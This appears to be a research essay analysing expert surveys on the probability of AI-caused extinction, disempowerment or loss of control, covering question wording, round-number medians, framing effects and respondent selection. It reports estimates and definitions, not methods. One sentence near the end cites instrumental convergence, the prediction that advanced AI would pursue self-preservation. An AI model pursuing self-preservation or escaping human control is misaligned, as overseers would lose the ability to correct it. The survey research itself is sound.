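The larger 2023 round makes chance a much less plausible explanation. The same steps give standard errors of 0.63 points for the general question, 1.01 for the loss-of-control version and 1.19 for the difference between them. The gap had shrunk to 3.2 points, but that is still 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100. The 2023 round was also a fairer test, because the 2022 results had already shown which gap to look for. Combining the two rounds, with more weight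 on the larger one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors.

If researchers' answers are consistent, the loss-of-control mean can at most equal the general mean, and these calculations test whether the two could be equal. If researchers think AI could also destroy humanity while people remain in control of it, the loss-of-control mean should be lower than the general one. For example, if they attribute 80% of the total risk to loss of control, the 2023 loss-of-control mean should have been about 13% (0.8 × 16.2%), more than six points below the actual 19.4%.

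Researchers seem to take other causes seriously. In the 2023 scenario ratings, they expressed substantial or extreme concern more often about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools than about a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe.

### Why did the median double?

In 2023, the median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice the median for the general question, but the mean was only a fifth higher (19.4% versus 16.2%). Grace suggested in 2022 that the median was "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%", where a few round-number answers can move it to either figure.

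The 2023 results fit this explanation. The share of people who answered 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for the loss-of-control version, which put the medians at 5% and 10%. The difference of about four percentage points between those shares doubled the median, though it is less than two standard errors. If ten of the 661 people who answered the loss-of-control version had written 5% instead of 10%, both medians would have been 5%.

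Other published figures also suggest that many answers were 5%. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more and 38% put it at 10% or more, so a fifth gave an answer of at least 5% but below 10%. AI Impacts notes that the 45th percentile of the extinction answers was 5%, the same as the overall median. The public data would show exactly how many people answered 5% or 10%.

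This bunching also makes a small slip in the paper matter. Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but their chart of the same results is labeled "10% or higher". The chart must be right, at least for the loss-of-control version, because the median there is exactly 10%, and it would be higher if 51% of people had answered more than 10%. The share who answered more than 10% could be a good deal smaller, since 10% is a natural number to write.

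The two versions differ more among the high answers. The middle half of the loss-of-control answers spanned 29 percentage points, so the top quarter were all 29% or higher, whereas the top quarter for the general question began between 19% and 24%. The exact gap means little, because quartiles can jump between round numbers just as medians can. But any explanation has to account for more people giving high answers, as well as for a few people moving from 5% to 10%.

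### Why might naming a cause raise the answer?

Partition dependence can't explain the gap, because both versions had a single blank. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the representativeness heuristic might explain it instead. People who use this mental shortcut judge how likely something is by how well it matches their picture of a typical case.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated its effects in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most of them thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

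P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The description of Linda fits a feminist much better than a bank teller, so adding that she is a feminist makes the statement less probable but more convincing.

Another of their experiments is closer to the ESPAI. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people. A different group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that causes such a flood, and gave higher answers. As in the ESPAI, the narrower event included a cause, and no one saw both versions.

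Many people probably picture an AI escaping human control when they think of an AI catastrophe. The phrase "future AI advances" is much vaguer and might bring to mind better translation software as easily as a takeover. A researcher who judges likelihood by what the wording brings to mind could therefore think a catastrophe more likely when the question mentions loss of control.

*Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers a more general account, in which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability depends on how that support compares with the support for the alternative:

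judged probability = support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative)

A broad description may fail to remind people of everything it covers. Its support can be smaller than the combined support for its parts once somebody names them:

support for "AI advances cause it" ≤ support for "loss of control causes it" + support for "AI causes it some other way"

This rule sets an upper limit on the support for the broad description, but no lower limit. Suppose a researcher's support for "AI advances cause it" is 1 and for the alternative is 9. The answer to the general question is then 10% (1 ÷ 10). If naming loss of control brings specific dangers to mind and raises the support to 2 while the alternative stays at 9, the answer is 18% (2 ÷ 11). The narrower event gets the higher number because the researcher had not thought of it when judging the wider one.

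On this account, the general answers may be too low because people forgot some of the dangers. If representativeness is responsible, the loss-of-control answers are probably too high, because a good story made the event seem more likely than it is. So the explanation determines which figure is closer to researchers' considered opinion.

#### Did some people read it as a different question?

Respondents could also have given a higher number without making any mistake about probability. The loss-of-control version has them estimate the chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the disaster. Some may have taken the inability as given, and estimated how likely disaster would be if humans could not control such systems. That is a conditional probability, and it can easily be higher than the chance of a disaster from any AI advance:

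P(disaster | humans can't control AI) = P(loss of control causes disaster) ÷ P(humans can't control AI)

A researcher might see a 20% chance that humans will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 10% chance overall that this inability will cause extinction or disempowerment. They would answer 10% to the intended question, but 50% if they read it as conditional on humans being unable to control AI. The 50% figure assumes that any disaster under that condition would result from the inability.

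Only a minority would have to read the question this way. If about 9% of respondents did so and answered 50% on average, while everyone else averaged the general question's 16.2%, the mean would rise by 3.2 points. This would also help explain why the loss-of-control version drew more high answers.

Others may have disagreed about what counts as a cause. Someone who blames the people in charge for losing control might not think that "AI advances" caused the disaster. For that person, the loss-of-control event is not a subset of the general one, so giving it a higher probability is not contradictory.

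#### Which evidence would separate the explanations?

The 2023 data could partly test support theory. According to AI Impacts, half of the participants rated the worrying scenarios, and they did so before reaching the extinction question, so they should have had specific dangers in mind whichever version they received. If forgetting explains the gap, they should have given higher answers to the general question than other participants did, and naming loss of control should have made less difference to their answers.

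The test would detect only a strong effect. If the gap was zero among people who rated the scenarios and 6.4 points among everyone else, averaging 3.2, the two gaps would differ by about 2.7 standard errors. If rating the scenarios only halved the gap, chance could easily hide the effect.

A new survey could better distinguish support theory from representativeness by giving some people the existing general question with a list of causes added, such as "through loss of human control, deliberate misuse or in any other way". The event would stay the same. If support theory is right, the list should raise the answers. Representativeness gives less reason to expect a rise, because a list of different causes doesn't make one convincing story.

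The survey could test the conditional reading by splitting the loss-of-control question in two. Respondents would first estimate the chance that humans will be unable to control advanced AI, and then the chance of disaster if that happens. Multiplying the two answers gives the probability that the existing question was meant to measure. If the products averaged well below 19.4%, that would suggest some respondents to the existing question had estimated only the second probability, although splitting a question can itself change people's answers.

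Showing both existing versions to the same person would also help. That person might notice the apparent contradiction and either correct their answers or explain why they are consistent.

I wouldn't put much weight on any single explanation yet. Chance is now the weakest explanation. The additional high answers fit slightly better with a minority misreading the question than with everyone's estimate rising a little. But a vivid picture of lost control could also have raised some people's estimates much more than others'.

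### What difference did a hundred-year limit make?

The hundred-year version had a mean of 14.4%, below the 16.2% for the general question, as expected for a narrower question. The median was 5% for both, which is unsurprising given how many people answer 5%.

The drop in the mean is about 1.7 standard errors, so on its own it could be chance. The share of people who answered at least 10% is stronger evidence. It was 41% for the hundred-year version and 47% for the general question, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The time limit probably lowered some answers, mostly those near 10%. It barely changed the spread of the middle half of the answers, which suggests that the more worried researchers mostly expect the danger within a century.

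If the means are taken at face value, 89% of the total risk (14.4 ÷ 16.2) falls in the next 100 years. With an allowance of two standard errors for chance, the share could be anywhere from about three-quarters to all of it. These are shares of the average probability, so people who gave high estimates affect them more.

Respondents' forecasts for HLMI are consistent with most of the danger falling before 2123. They gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which leaves 76 years for a disaster within the limit. AI Impacts reports that other participants, asked about machines taking over every occupation, gave a 50% chance only by 2116. If researchers thought that only AI of that kind could destroy humanity, a 100-year limit should have lowered their estimates far more than it did.

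The small drop could also mean that many respondents paid little attention to the time limit. A researcher with a vague sense that the risk is "about 5%" might write 5% whether the question covers a century or all of time. Randomly assigning respondents a limit of 30, 100 or 1,000 years would show how much the length of the period affects their answers.

The loss-of-control answers also make it harder to tell when respondents expect the risk to come. The mean estimate was 19.4% for loss of control at any time and 14.4% for disaster from any AI advance within 100 years. If both figures reflected one consistent set of beliefs, at least five percentage points of risk would have to come after the first century. But the mean for the general question without a time limit was 16.2%, which leaves only 1.8 points for that later period.

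AI Impacts uses the hundred-year result to support its headline figure of 5%, reasoning that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance overall. This reasoning is sound for any one person with consistent beliefs. But applied to the loss-of-control version, it would put the overall chance at 10% or more, while the people who answered the general question gave a median of 5%. Their direct answers are better evidence for the headline figure than an inference from a narrower question.

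## What did the 2021 survey mean by a "drastically less" valuable future, and what did it find?

In the 2021 survey, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked people how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". This question compares the actual future with a possible one, whereas the ESPAI's extinction questions are about a specific disaster. The median answer was 20% when the cause was too little technical safety research, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended, according to Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). The means were about 30% and 40%.

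Respondents needed to know which better future to compare ours with, and how big a shortfall counts as drastic, to estimate how likely a "drastically less" valuable future is. Bensinger's notes explained the comparison for one of the two questions. They didn't specify how big the shortfall had to be, and readers argued about that after the results came out.

### Which better future?

A note on the research question described the comparison world, which is as similar to ours as possible except that civilisation puts a huge effort into technical AI safety. As an example, Bensinger imagined technology for running human minds on computers, which lets ten thousand top researchers work together on safety for what feels to them like 200 years. They finish well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and the technology somehow changes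 nothing else.

The note also ruled out a comparison with a world in which God hands humanity a perfect program, since almost any future would look poor beside that one. When the comparison is with the world of the ten thousand researchers, a loss counts only if more safety research would have prevented it, because a disaster that no amount of research could avert would ruin both worlds equally.

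The question on intentions had no such note. One respondent, who answered 80%, asked whether the better world in the comparison was one where AI systems somehow do what their deployers want, or one where humanity makes a serious effort to solve the problem and may still fail. This person assumed the first.

Bensinger had planned to ask only about research, but added the question on intentions after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested something like it. Someone who expects AI to go wrong even after an enormous research effort should give a higher answer to the question on intentions than to the one on research.

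### What the respondents answered

Bensinger published the answers in a spreadsheet without names. One of the 44 people gave ranges (10–50% on research and 10–90% on intentions), which leaves 43 usable pairs:

| | Too little safety research | AI not doing what deployers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 30% | 40% |
| Middle half of the answers | 10% to 50% | 15% to 63% |
| Lowest and highest | 1.9% and 98% | 2% and 98% |
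| Gave 10% or more | 37 of 43 | 39 of 43 |
| Gave more than 10% | 27 of 43 | 34 of 43 |
| Gave 50% or more | 11 of 43 | 18 of 43 |

Respondents who work on the same problem, often for the same employer, gave answers that covered nearly the whole possible range. The respondent with the lowest answers said they were not due to doubts about whether AGI would be built, and gave humans a 94% chance of building it. Many others wrote that their numbers were unstable. One said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could move their answers by tens of percentage points.

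Among the 27 people who had done a lot of technical safety research, the median answer was 25% to the question about research and 40% to the question about intentions. Among the ten who had worked only on strategy or governance, the medians were 12% and 16.5%.

Everyone answered both questions. Twenty-nine people gave a higher figure for intentions than for research, nine gave the same figure for both, and five gave a higher figure for research. The average difference of ten percentage points is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But twelve people whose answers on intentions were at least 20 points higher account for more than four-fifths of that difference, and the median difference was only five points.

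The comments explain many of these differences. A respondent who gave 26% and 66% listed three ways AI could still go wrong after plenty of research: the builders might apply the solution badly or not at all, safe systems might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or the problem might have no solution. Another, who gave 20% and 90%, thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

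Some respondents had reasons to give the higher figure for too little research. One, who answered 10% for that question and 5% for AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, thought a massive research effort might also fix failures of coordination, including ones that could lead to nuclear war. Those failures would count as losses from too little research even if every AI system did what its deployers intended. Either event could therefore happen without the other, and the gap between the medians comes mostly from a difference in what the questions cover and is not a framing effect.

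### A prediction that failed at exactly 10%

The survey was partly a check on a prediction Bensinger made in September 2017, after talking to a researcher outside MIRI. Bensinger thought at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability above 10% to the claim that researchers will fail to solve one or more technical safety problems, and that the future will permanently lose a drastic amount of value as a result. When Bensinger repeated the prediction in an online debate in 2021, another participant offered to bet against it.

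Nineteen of the respondents named one of those organisations as their employer and said they had done a lot of technical or strategic work. Eleven of them (58%) answered the question on research with a probability above 10%, which Bensinger considered reasonably close to the claim. Among the technical researchers, 10 of 15 (67%) did so. If the true share had been 80%, a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer people giving that answer only about one time in 40. Bensinger attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field since 2017, but also wrote that it cast doubt on the original claim.

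The prediction failed only because it specified "more than" 10%. Five of the 19 answered exactly 10%, and including them, 16 (84%) gave 10% or more. Round-number answers had a similar effect on the ESPAI's medians.

The choice of question also mattered. On the question about intentions, 15 of the 19 (79%) answered above 10%, almost exactly the share Bensinger had predicted. That question may match the 2017 claim better in one respect, because the claim included safety problems that nobody could solve, which the question on research leaves out. But it also includes disasters in which researchers find a solution and the builders ignore it, which makes it a worse match in that respect.

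Bensinger had also invited readers to forecast the results before seeing them. A commenter later listed six forecasts of the median answer to the question on research. Five were below the actual 20%, whereas Bensinger had overestimated how worried safety researchers were.

### How people read the questions

One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found "drastically less" confusing. It could describe a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still, or it could describe a ruined world. The respondent would have given a higher probability for the first meaning and a lower one for the second, and tried to answer with a number in between. If those probabilities were 30% and 10%, for example, the 20% answer would not be the respondent's estimate for either outcome.

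Another respondent gave 50% on the question about intentions and included in that estimate a future very different from extinction. Human preferences might be so incoherent that any AI could only shape them into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. People would get what they had come to want, but they would have disliked the result had they formed their views in a slightly different way. The respondent wondered whether this was a central example of a drastic loss.

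Four people said how their own answer would change if they understood a question differently:

| Question | Answer given | Other reading | Answer on that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 50% | The "most plausible narrow reading" | About 15% |
| Intentions | 56% | The literal meaning of AI not doing what its deployers wanted | About 38% |
| Intentions | 96% | A disaster doesn't count as unintended if the deployers didn't care | About 85% |
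| Research | 15% | Research includes carefully building the first AGI | About 30% |

The person who gave 50% was worried that the wording also covered worlds that never build advanced AI that pursues what people want. If a near-ideal future requires such AI, a world without it falls far short, and its AI systems have, in a trivial sense, failed to do what people wanted. Leaving out such cases reduced the estimate by more than two-thirds.

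The respondent who gave 56% understood the question to be about AI that is systematically bad for the future. The question's literal wording covers any AI that departs from its deployers' wishes, and departing from bad wishes could make the future better.

These comments are unusually direct evidence about wording because the same people gave two figures, presumably with the same beliefs behind both, and each person's figures differed by 11 to 35 percentage points. In the ESPAI, each person saw only one version of the extinction question, so the effect of a phrase can be measured only by comparing groups.

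But they were a small group, and an unrepresentative one, because people who notice an ambiguity are the most likely to write about it. If the alternatives replaced the three answers on intentions, the mean for all 43 people would fall only from 40% to just under 39%, and the median would stay at 30%. We don't know how much the other respondents' answers depended on their reading of the question.

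The note about the comparison world could also change an answer. Before the results appeared, one reader wrote out an estimate for the question on research, settling on 2.5% and then raising it to 4% after reading the note. The same reader doubted that the imagined world made sense, arguing that ten thousand researchers with 200 years would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical and would turn to moral philosophy and politics.

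#### Were the highest answers conditional?

A reader of the results suspected that some respondents had assumed the causes would occur, and so had estimated the chance of a drastic loss if humanity does too little safety research or if AI systems don't do what their deployers intend. The same mistake could have raised the answers to the ESPAI's loss-of-control version.

Another commenter replied that at least one person working on long-term AI risk holds views this extreme, and so expected that the people who gave high answers had read the question correctly. The comments in the survey fit that reply. Six people gave 80% or more on the intentions question, and none of the three who explained their answers wrote as if the cause was certain. One of them expected deployers to be careless and discussed whether the resulting deaths would count as unintended. The other three left no comment, so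 they may have misread the question.

### How much loss is drastic?

After the results appeared, a reader asked whether "drastically less" was meant in relative or absolute terms. If humanity could one day settle many galaxies, 0.1% of the future's value might exceed the value of everything on Earth today. Losing that 0.1% would be enormous in absolute terms, even though the future would still be 99.9% as good as it could have been.

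Bensinger had meant a large relative change, and pointed to the word "overall" in the questions and to the survey's title, "Existential risk from AI", which every respondent could see. By an absolute standard, almost anything would be drastic, because galaxies are constantly moving out of reach. As Bensinger understood it, each day of delay in settling the universe loses hundreds of thousands of stars. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that a delay of more than ten million years would reduce the future's value only about as much as one percentage point of existential risk. On that estimate, a century's delay would reduce it by less than a ten-millionth.

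Bensinger and the reader disagreed about the cutoff for this relative standard. Bensinger would count the loss of 10% of all reachable galaxies as a clear existential catastrophe, but not the loss of a single galaxy. The reader could imagine people who care a great deal about the far future seeing 90% of the possible value as "basically an existential win", and thought some respondents might have taken "drastically" to mean a loss of more than 30% or 50%.

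The usual definitions don't settle this. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Bostrom's phrase "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential, which doesn't include a number. It also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sets no exact threshold but requires most of humanity's potential to be lost, with "very little" left. Convergence Analysis recommends reserving the term "existential catastrophe" for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential.

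Several definitions in Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) also leave room for judgement, because they require the loss of a "large fraction" of the future's value, and Greaves considers both 90% and 50% reasonable figures. Measuring the fraction also requires a zero point. Greaves sets it at humanity's immediate and painless extinction, so a future worse than extinction loses more than 100% of the value.

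A cutoff of 10% is therefore much lower than any of these authors propose. After another commenter quoted Ord's sentence, Bensinger accepted that the 10% standard was unusual and was glad to have kept it out of the survey, because respondents had probably used a standard closer to Ord's. Bensinger still found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future's value is not an existential catastrophe.

### One forecast under three cutoffs

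Suppose a researcher has the following (invented) forecast. Every loss in it results from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, and the shares refer to the value of the future in which they do:

| Outcome | Probability | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| The future is about as good as it could have been | 70% | 0% |
| The future is very good, but somewhat worse than it could have been | 15% | 20% |
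| Humanity survives, but most of the value is lost | 10% | 60% |
| Humanity dies out | 5% | 100% |

The researcher's answer depends on how big a loss has to be before it is drastic:

Loss of at least 10%: 15% + 10% + 5% = 30%

Loss of at least 50%: 10% + 5% = 15%

Loss of at least 90%: 5%

The same forecast gives an answer of 30% under the lowest cutoff and 5% under the highest. The 30% equals the median answer to the question about intentions in Bensinger's survey, and the 5% equals the ESPAI's median for extinction or disempowerment. One person with consistent beliefs could give both answers by applying different cutoffs, though real respondents may have had very different forecasts in mind.

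The reader who objected to the wording also suggested avoiding cutoffs by asking what fraction of the future's value people expect to be lost. This researcher would answer 14% (0.15 × 20% + 0.10 × 60% + 0.05 × 100%). The answer doesn't depend on anyone's idea of "drastic", but it combines likely small losses and unlikely total ones in a single number.

Another researcher might see a 30% chance of losing 98% of the future's value and a 70% chance of losing none, and would answer 30% under all three cutoffs. Bensinger had this kind of view in mind when he left the phrase vague. If failure with AGI almost always destroys at least 98% of the future's value, it makes no difference whether the cutoff is 50% or 80%.

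The comments suggest that the survey reached both kinds of people. The respondent who gave 98% and 96% wrote that even a future in which someone salvages a little value would have orders of magnitude less than humanity could have had. The respondent who split the difference would have given a different number for each meaning.

The choice of which better future to compare ours with can matter as much as the cutoff. If our future is worth 60 units and the future with ten thousand safety researchers is worth 100, the loss is 40%. If we instead compare ours with the best future humanity could realistically achieve, and that is worth 200, the loss is 70%. With a cutoff of 50%, only the comparison with the best achievable future makes the loss drastic.

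Later work on the long-term future has been more explicit about both. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers how to improve futures in which humanity survives, since these could still fall far short of what is possible. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series, measures futures against a "best feasible" future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It calls a future near-best if it has at least 90% of that value, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. A future with 60% of the best feasible value would therefore be mostly great, but Bensinger's 10% cutoff, applied to the same standard, would make it a catastrophe.

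Bensinger agreed that a new version of the survey should probably state a number. The reader wanted to see answers for losses of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of the future's value, but worried that showing people all five would influence their replies. Giving each person one cutoff at random would avoid that problem. If the answers were about the same at 10% and at 90%, most respondents would be expecting a loss of either less than 10% or more than 90%, and the vagueness of "drastically" would have had little effect on the results.

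## Does wording or the choice of respondents explain safety researchers' higher estimates?

Bensinger's 2021 survey of people who work on AI risk produced medians of 20% and 30%, while the ESPAI's median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%. Wording could explain the gap, because Bensinger asked about futures "drastically less" valuable than they could have been, which include more outcomes than extinction, but so could the choice of respondents. People who think AI could well ruin the future have a reason to work on preventing that, so a survey of people in this field will tend to find high estimates whatever its wording. AI researchers in general may give lower estimates for a similar reason, since someone who expected the technology to end in catastrophe might have chosen another career.

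The raw gap therefore mixes the effects of wording and the choice of respondents. Separating them requires comparing how roughly similar groups answer different questions, or how different groups answer roughly the same question. A few other surveys allow rough versions of both comparisons.

### A wider question that got lower answers

In August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Their paper, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), reported which kinds of catastrophe the respondents thought most likely. Clarke posted their overall estimates separately, in a comment on Bensinger's results. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%.

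The survey team used a broad definition, under which a catastrophe was due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included wars, deliberate misuse, and a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. One reader noticed that it also included a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI could have prevented it. The team replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clear to respondents.

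Bensinger's question on intentions covers far fewer causes, because it counts only losses that come from AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted. If "drastically less" and "existential catastrophe" describe the same degree of loss, a consistent respondent can't give Bensinger's event a higher probability than the 2020 one. Clarke made the same point and concluded that the 2020 figures should have been higher than Bensinger's. They were far lower, with a median of 10% against 30% and a mean of 23% against 40%.

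The mismatch grows if the comparison covers only AI systems with the wrong goals. Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that a catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among several scenarios. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios about such systems. War and misuse each had a median between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. If half of the 2020 estimate of 23% came from AI with the wrong goals, the part that matches the question on intentions would be about 12%, less than a third of the 40% in Bensinger's survey. This figure is rough, because the people who gave the highest overall estimates may also have given such systems a larger share of the probability.

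### Did the phrases sound different?

Clarke and Bensinger tried to explain the difference. Clarke suggested that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though both surveys meant much the same thing. Some of the 2020 respondents may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. The questionnaire defined the term, but Clarke remarked that people often don't read the clarifications. Either effect would lower the 2020 answers relative to Bensinger's.

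Neither survey tested this, because each used only one of the phrases. The 2020 survey does show how far the same people's answers moved when the content of the question changed:

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| At any time, if certain groups stopped working on AI safety and governance | 25% | 32% |

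The groups in the last row are people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, the movements behind much of the early work on AI risk. Respondents had to imagine that these people put no further money or effort into the problem and that nothing else important changed. The medians for the same respondents range from 5% to 25%, a wider gap than the one between the ESPAI and Bensinger's question on research. So the choice of question can greatly change estimates even when the respondents are the same. But the questions were openly about different things, so these medians don't measure how much people raise their estimates just because a phrase sounds likelier.

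### The menu of answers

Bensinger's respondents typed in a probability, while the 2020 respondents picked one from a list of 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that offering so many low options leads people to think low answers are normal. The low options also came first, and Bensinger had to scroll three pages to reach 65%, but doubted that the order had much effect. The 2020 survey team chose a list on the advice of someone they consulted about survey design, because people reason poorly about very small probabilities.

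The list of options probably lowered some of the highest answers. Its middle option was 20%, so a respondent with no idea might have picked 20% from the list but written 50% in a blank box. If this was true of a fifth of respondents, the list would have lowered the mean by six percentage points (0.2 × 30).

The median is harder to explain this way. At least half of the respondents chose 10% or less, which is below the middle of the list, so a pull towards the middle would have raised their answers. The list could have lowered the median only if, as Bensinger suggested, people treated the spread of options as a hint about what a sensible researcher believes. That may have happened, but such a hint seems a weaker influence on people who had spent years thinking about the subject than on the general public.

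### How much came from one institute?

Both surveys went to people at MIRI and three other organisations. The 2020 survey also went to eight organisations that Bensinger left out and to some independent researchers. Bensinger noted that the 2020 list contained fewer AI researchers and more groups that focused mainly on issues other than advanced AI.

Only Bensinger's survey covered OpenAI and DeepMind, but this doesn't seem to have raised its results. Six respondents named OpenAI as their employer, and their median estimates were 12.5% on the research question and 26% on the intentions question, both below the figures for the whole survey. Nobody named DeepMind. Former OpenAI staff could have been more worried, but they can't be identified in the published data.

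MIRI is a better candidate, because its researchers are unusually pessimistic. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked there (19%), compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey (2%). On the question on intentions, the lowest answer from the five was 66%. Bensinger's spreadsheet makes it possible to take them out and recalculate:

| Respondents in the 2021 survey | People | Median, research | Median, intentions | Mean, research | Mean, intentions |
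|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with usable answers | 43 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Without the five who named MIRI | 38 | 15% | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| Only people who named another employer | 22 | 12.5% | 26% | 19% | 28% |
| Only the three other organisations in both surveys | 16 | 12.5% | 25% | 21% | 30% |

Removing the five lowers both means by about five points and the median on research from 20% to 15%, but the median on intentions stays at 30%. This may understate MIRI's influence, because Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people there, and some of the 16 usable answers from people who didn't name an employer could also be from MIRI. The third row leaves out all 16, which overcorrects, since many of them surely worked elsewhere.

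The last row comes closest to holding the respondents fixed. Among people at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, the answers on research almost match the 2020 survey's median of 10% and mean of 23%. The answers on intentions are still higher, with a median of 25%, but none of the 16 people answered between 15% and 35%, so one more answer would have moved the median to 15% if it was low or 35% if it was high.

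Chance also becomes a better explanation as the gap between the groups narrows. If the 2020 answers varied about as widely as the 2021 ones, the 17-point difference between the means (40% and 23%) is about three standard errors. Without the five respondents from MIRI, the difference is 12 points, a little over two standard errors. For the 16 people it is seven points, which chance could easily produce. So who answered accounts for a good part of the disagreement between these two surveys, even though both went to specialists in AI risk. It doesn't explain why answers to the 2020 survey weren't higher, given its wider definition. A tendency to read "catastrophe" as extinction would help explain that, and so would the menu.

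### Did it matter who sent the survey?

Some respondents had followed the online debate that led to the survey, and Bensinger thought the debate might have anchored their answers. Knowing that he considered the risk high might also have made them want to give answers he would agree with.

A later experiment suggests how large this effect might be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled an audience at Harvard before and after Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event lasted about an hour and included a discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

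If an hour of argument from MIRI's president moved the average by about six points and raised no expert's estimate, the sender's name on an email probably had a smaller effect. The comparison isn't perfect. The Harvard poll was anonymous, while Bensinger removed the respondents' names only before publishing, and people may care more about the opinion of a colleague than of a speaker they will never meet.

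Social pressure can also push answers down. One person who took a survey of safety researchers in August 2020, apparently this one, recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%, but gave the honest figure anyway. Others may have given lower figures than they believed, though an email from someone known to be very worried might have made them more comfortable with a high number.

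### Similar questions for different people

The opposite comparison keeps the question about the same and changes who answers it. The oldest example is Müller and Bostrom's poll from 2012 and 2013. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. Wording can't explain this threefold difference, since everyone answered the same poll. The post points out that response bias could have affected both groups, because people who found the subject silly may have thrown the survey away.

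The best recent comparison comes from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026, attendees estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The organisers published answers from the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%.

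The ESPAI's hundred-year version is the natural counterpart to the summit question. In 2023, its median answer was 5% and its mean was 14.4%. The two surveys' means differ by about 20 points, or six standard errors, so the gap is not due to chance. The summit question also covers 74 years instead of 100, which should have made its answers slightly lower.

Two other differences in wording probably raised the estimates. The summit question named no cause, so a pandemic or nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI would count. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question also left out the ESPAI's requirement that disempowerment be as severe as extinction. Another respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which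 they wrote "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". That person might have given a much lower number under the ESPAI's wording. The published answers don't show how many others were in the same position.

The summit's respondents were also a narrow sample of safety specialists. A critic guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and complained that organisers had circulated memos by prominent members of that group. An organiser agreed that the event selected for people with a certain outlook, but thought many had answered before reading the memos.

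#### Is it knowledge or self-selection?

Safety researchers might give higher estimates because they know more about the arguments, or because people who were already worried went into safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, including academics, engineers and a few safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of giving probabilities. Average agreement with "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

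This is a large difference for identical wording. But every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, so the averages probably come from only seven people. Most of these researchers had also taken part in the fellowship in Cambridge that funded the study.

Field also measured how well people knew some basic AI safety ideas, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. People who knew this idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but so small a correlation is weak evidence for that. Worried people also have more reason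 to read about the subject. In Field's experiment, participants read a randomly chosen passage partway through the survey and their views barely changed, which gives little support to the idea that reading creates the worry.

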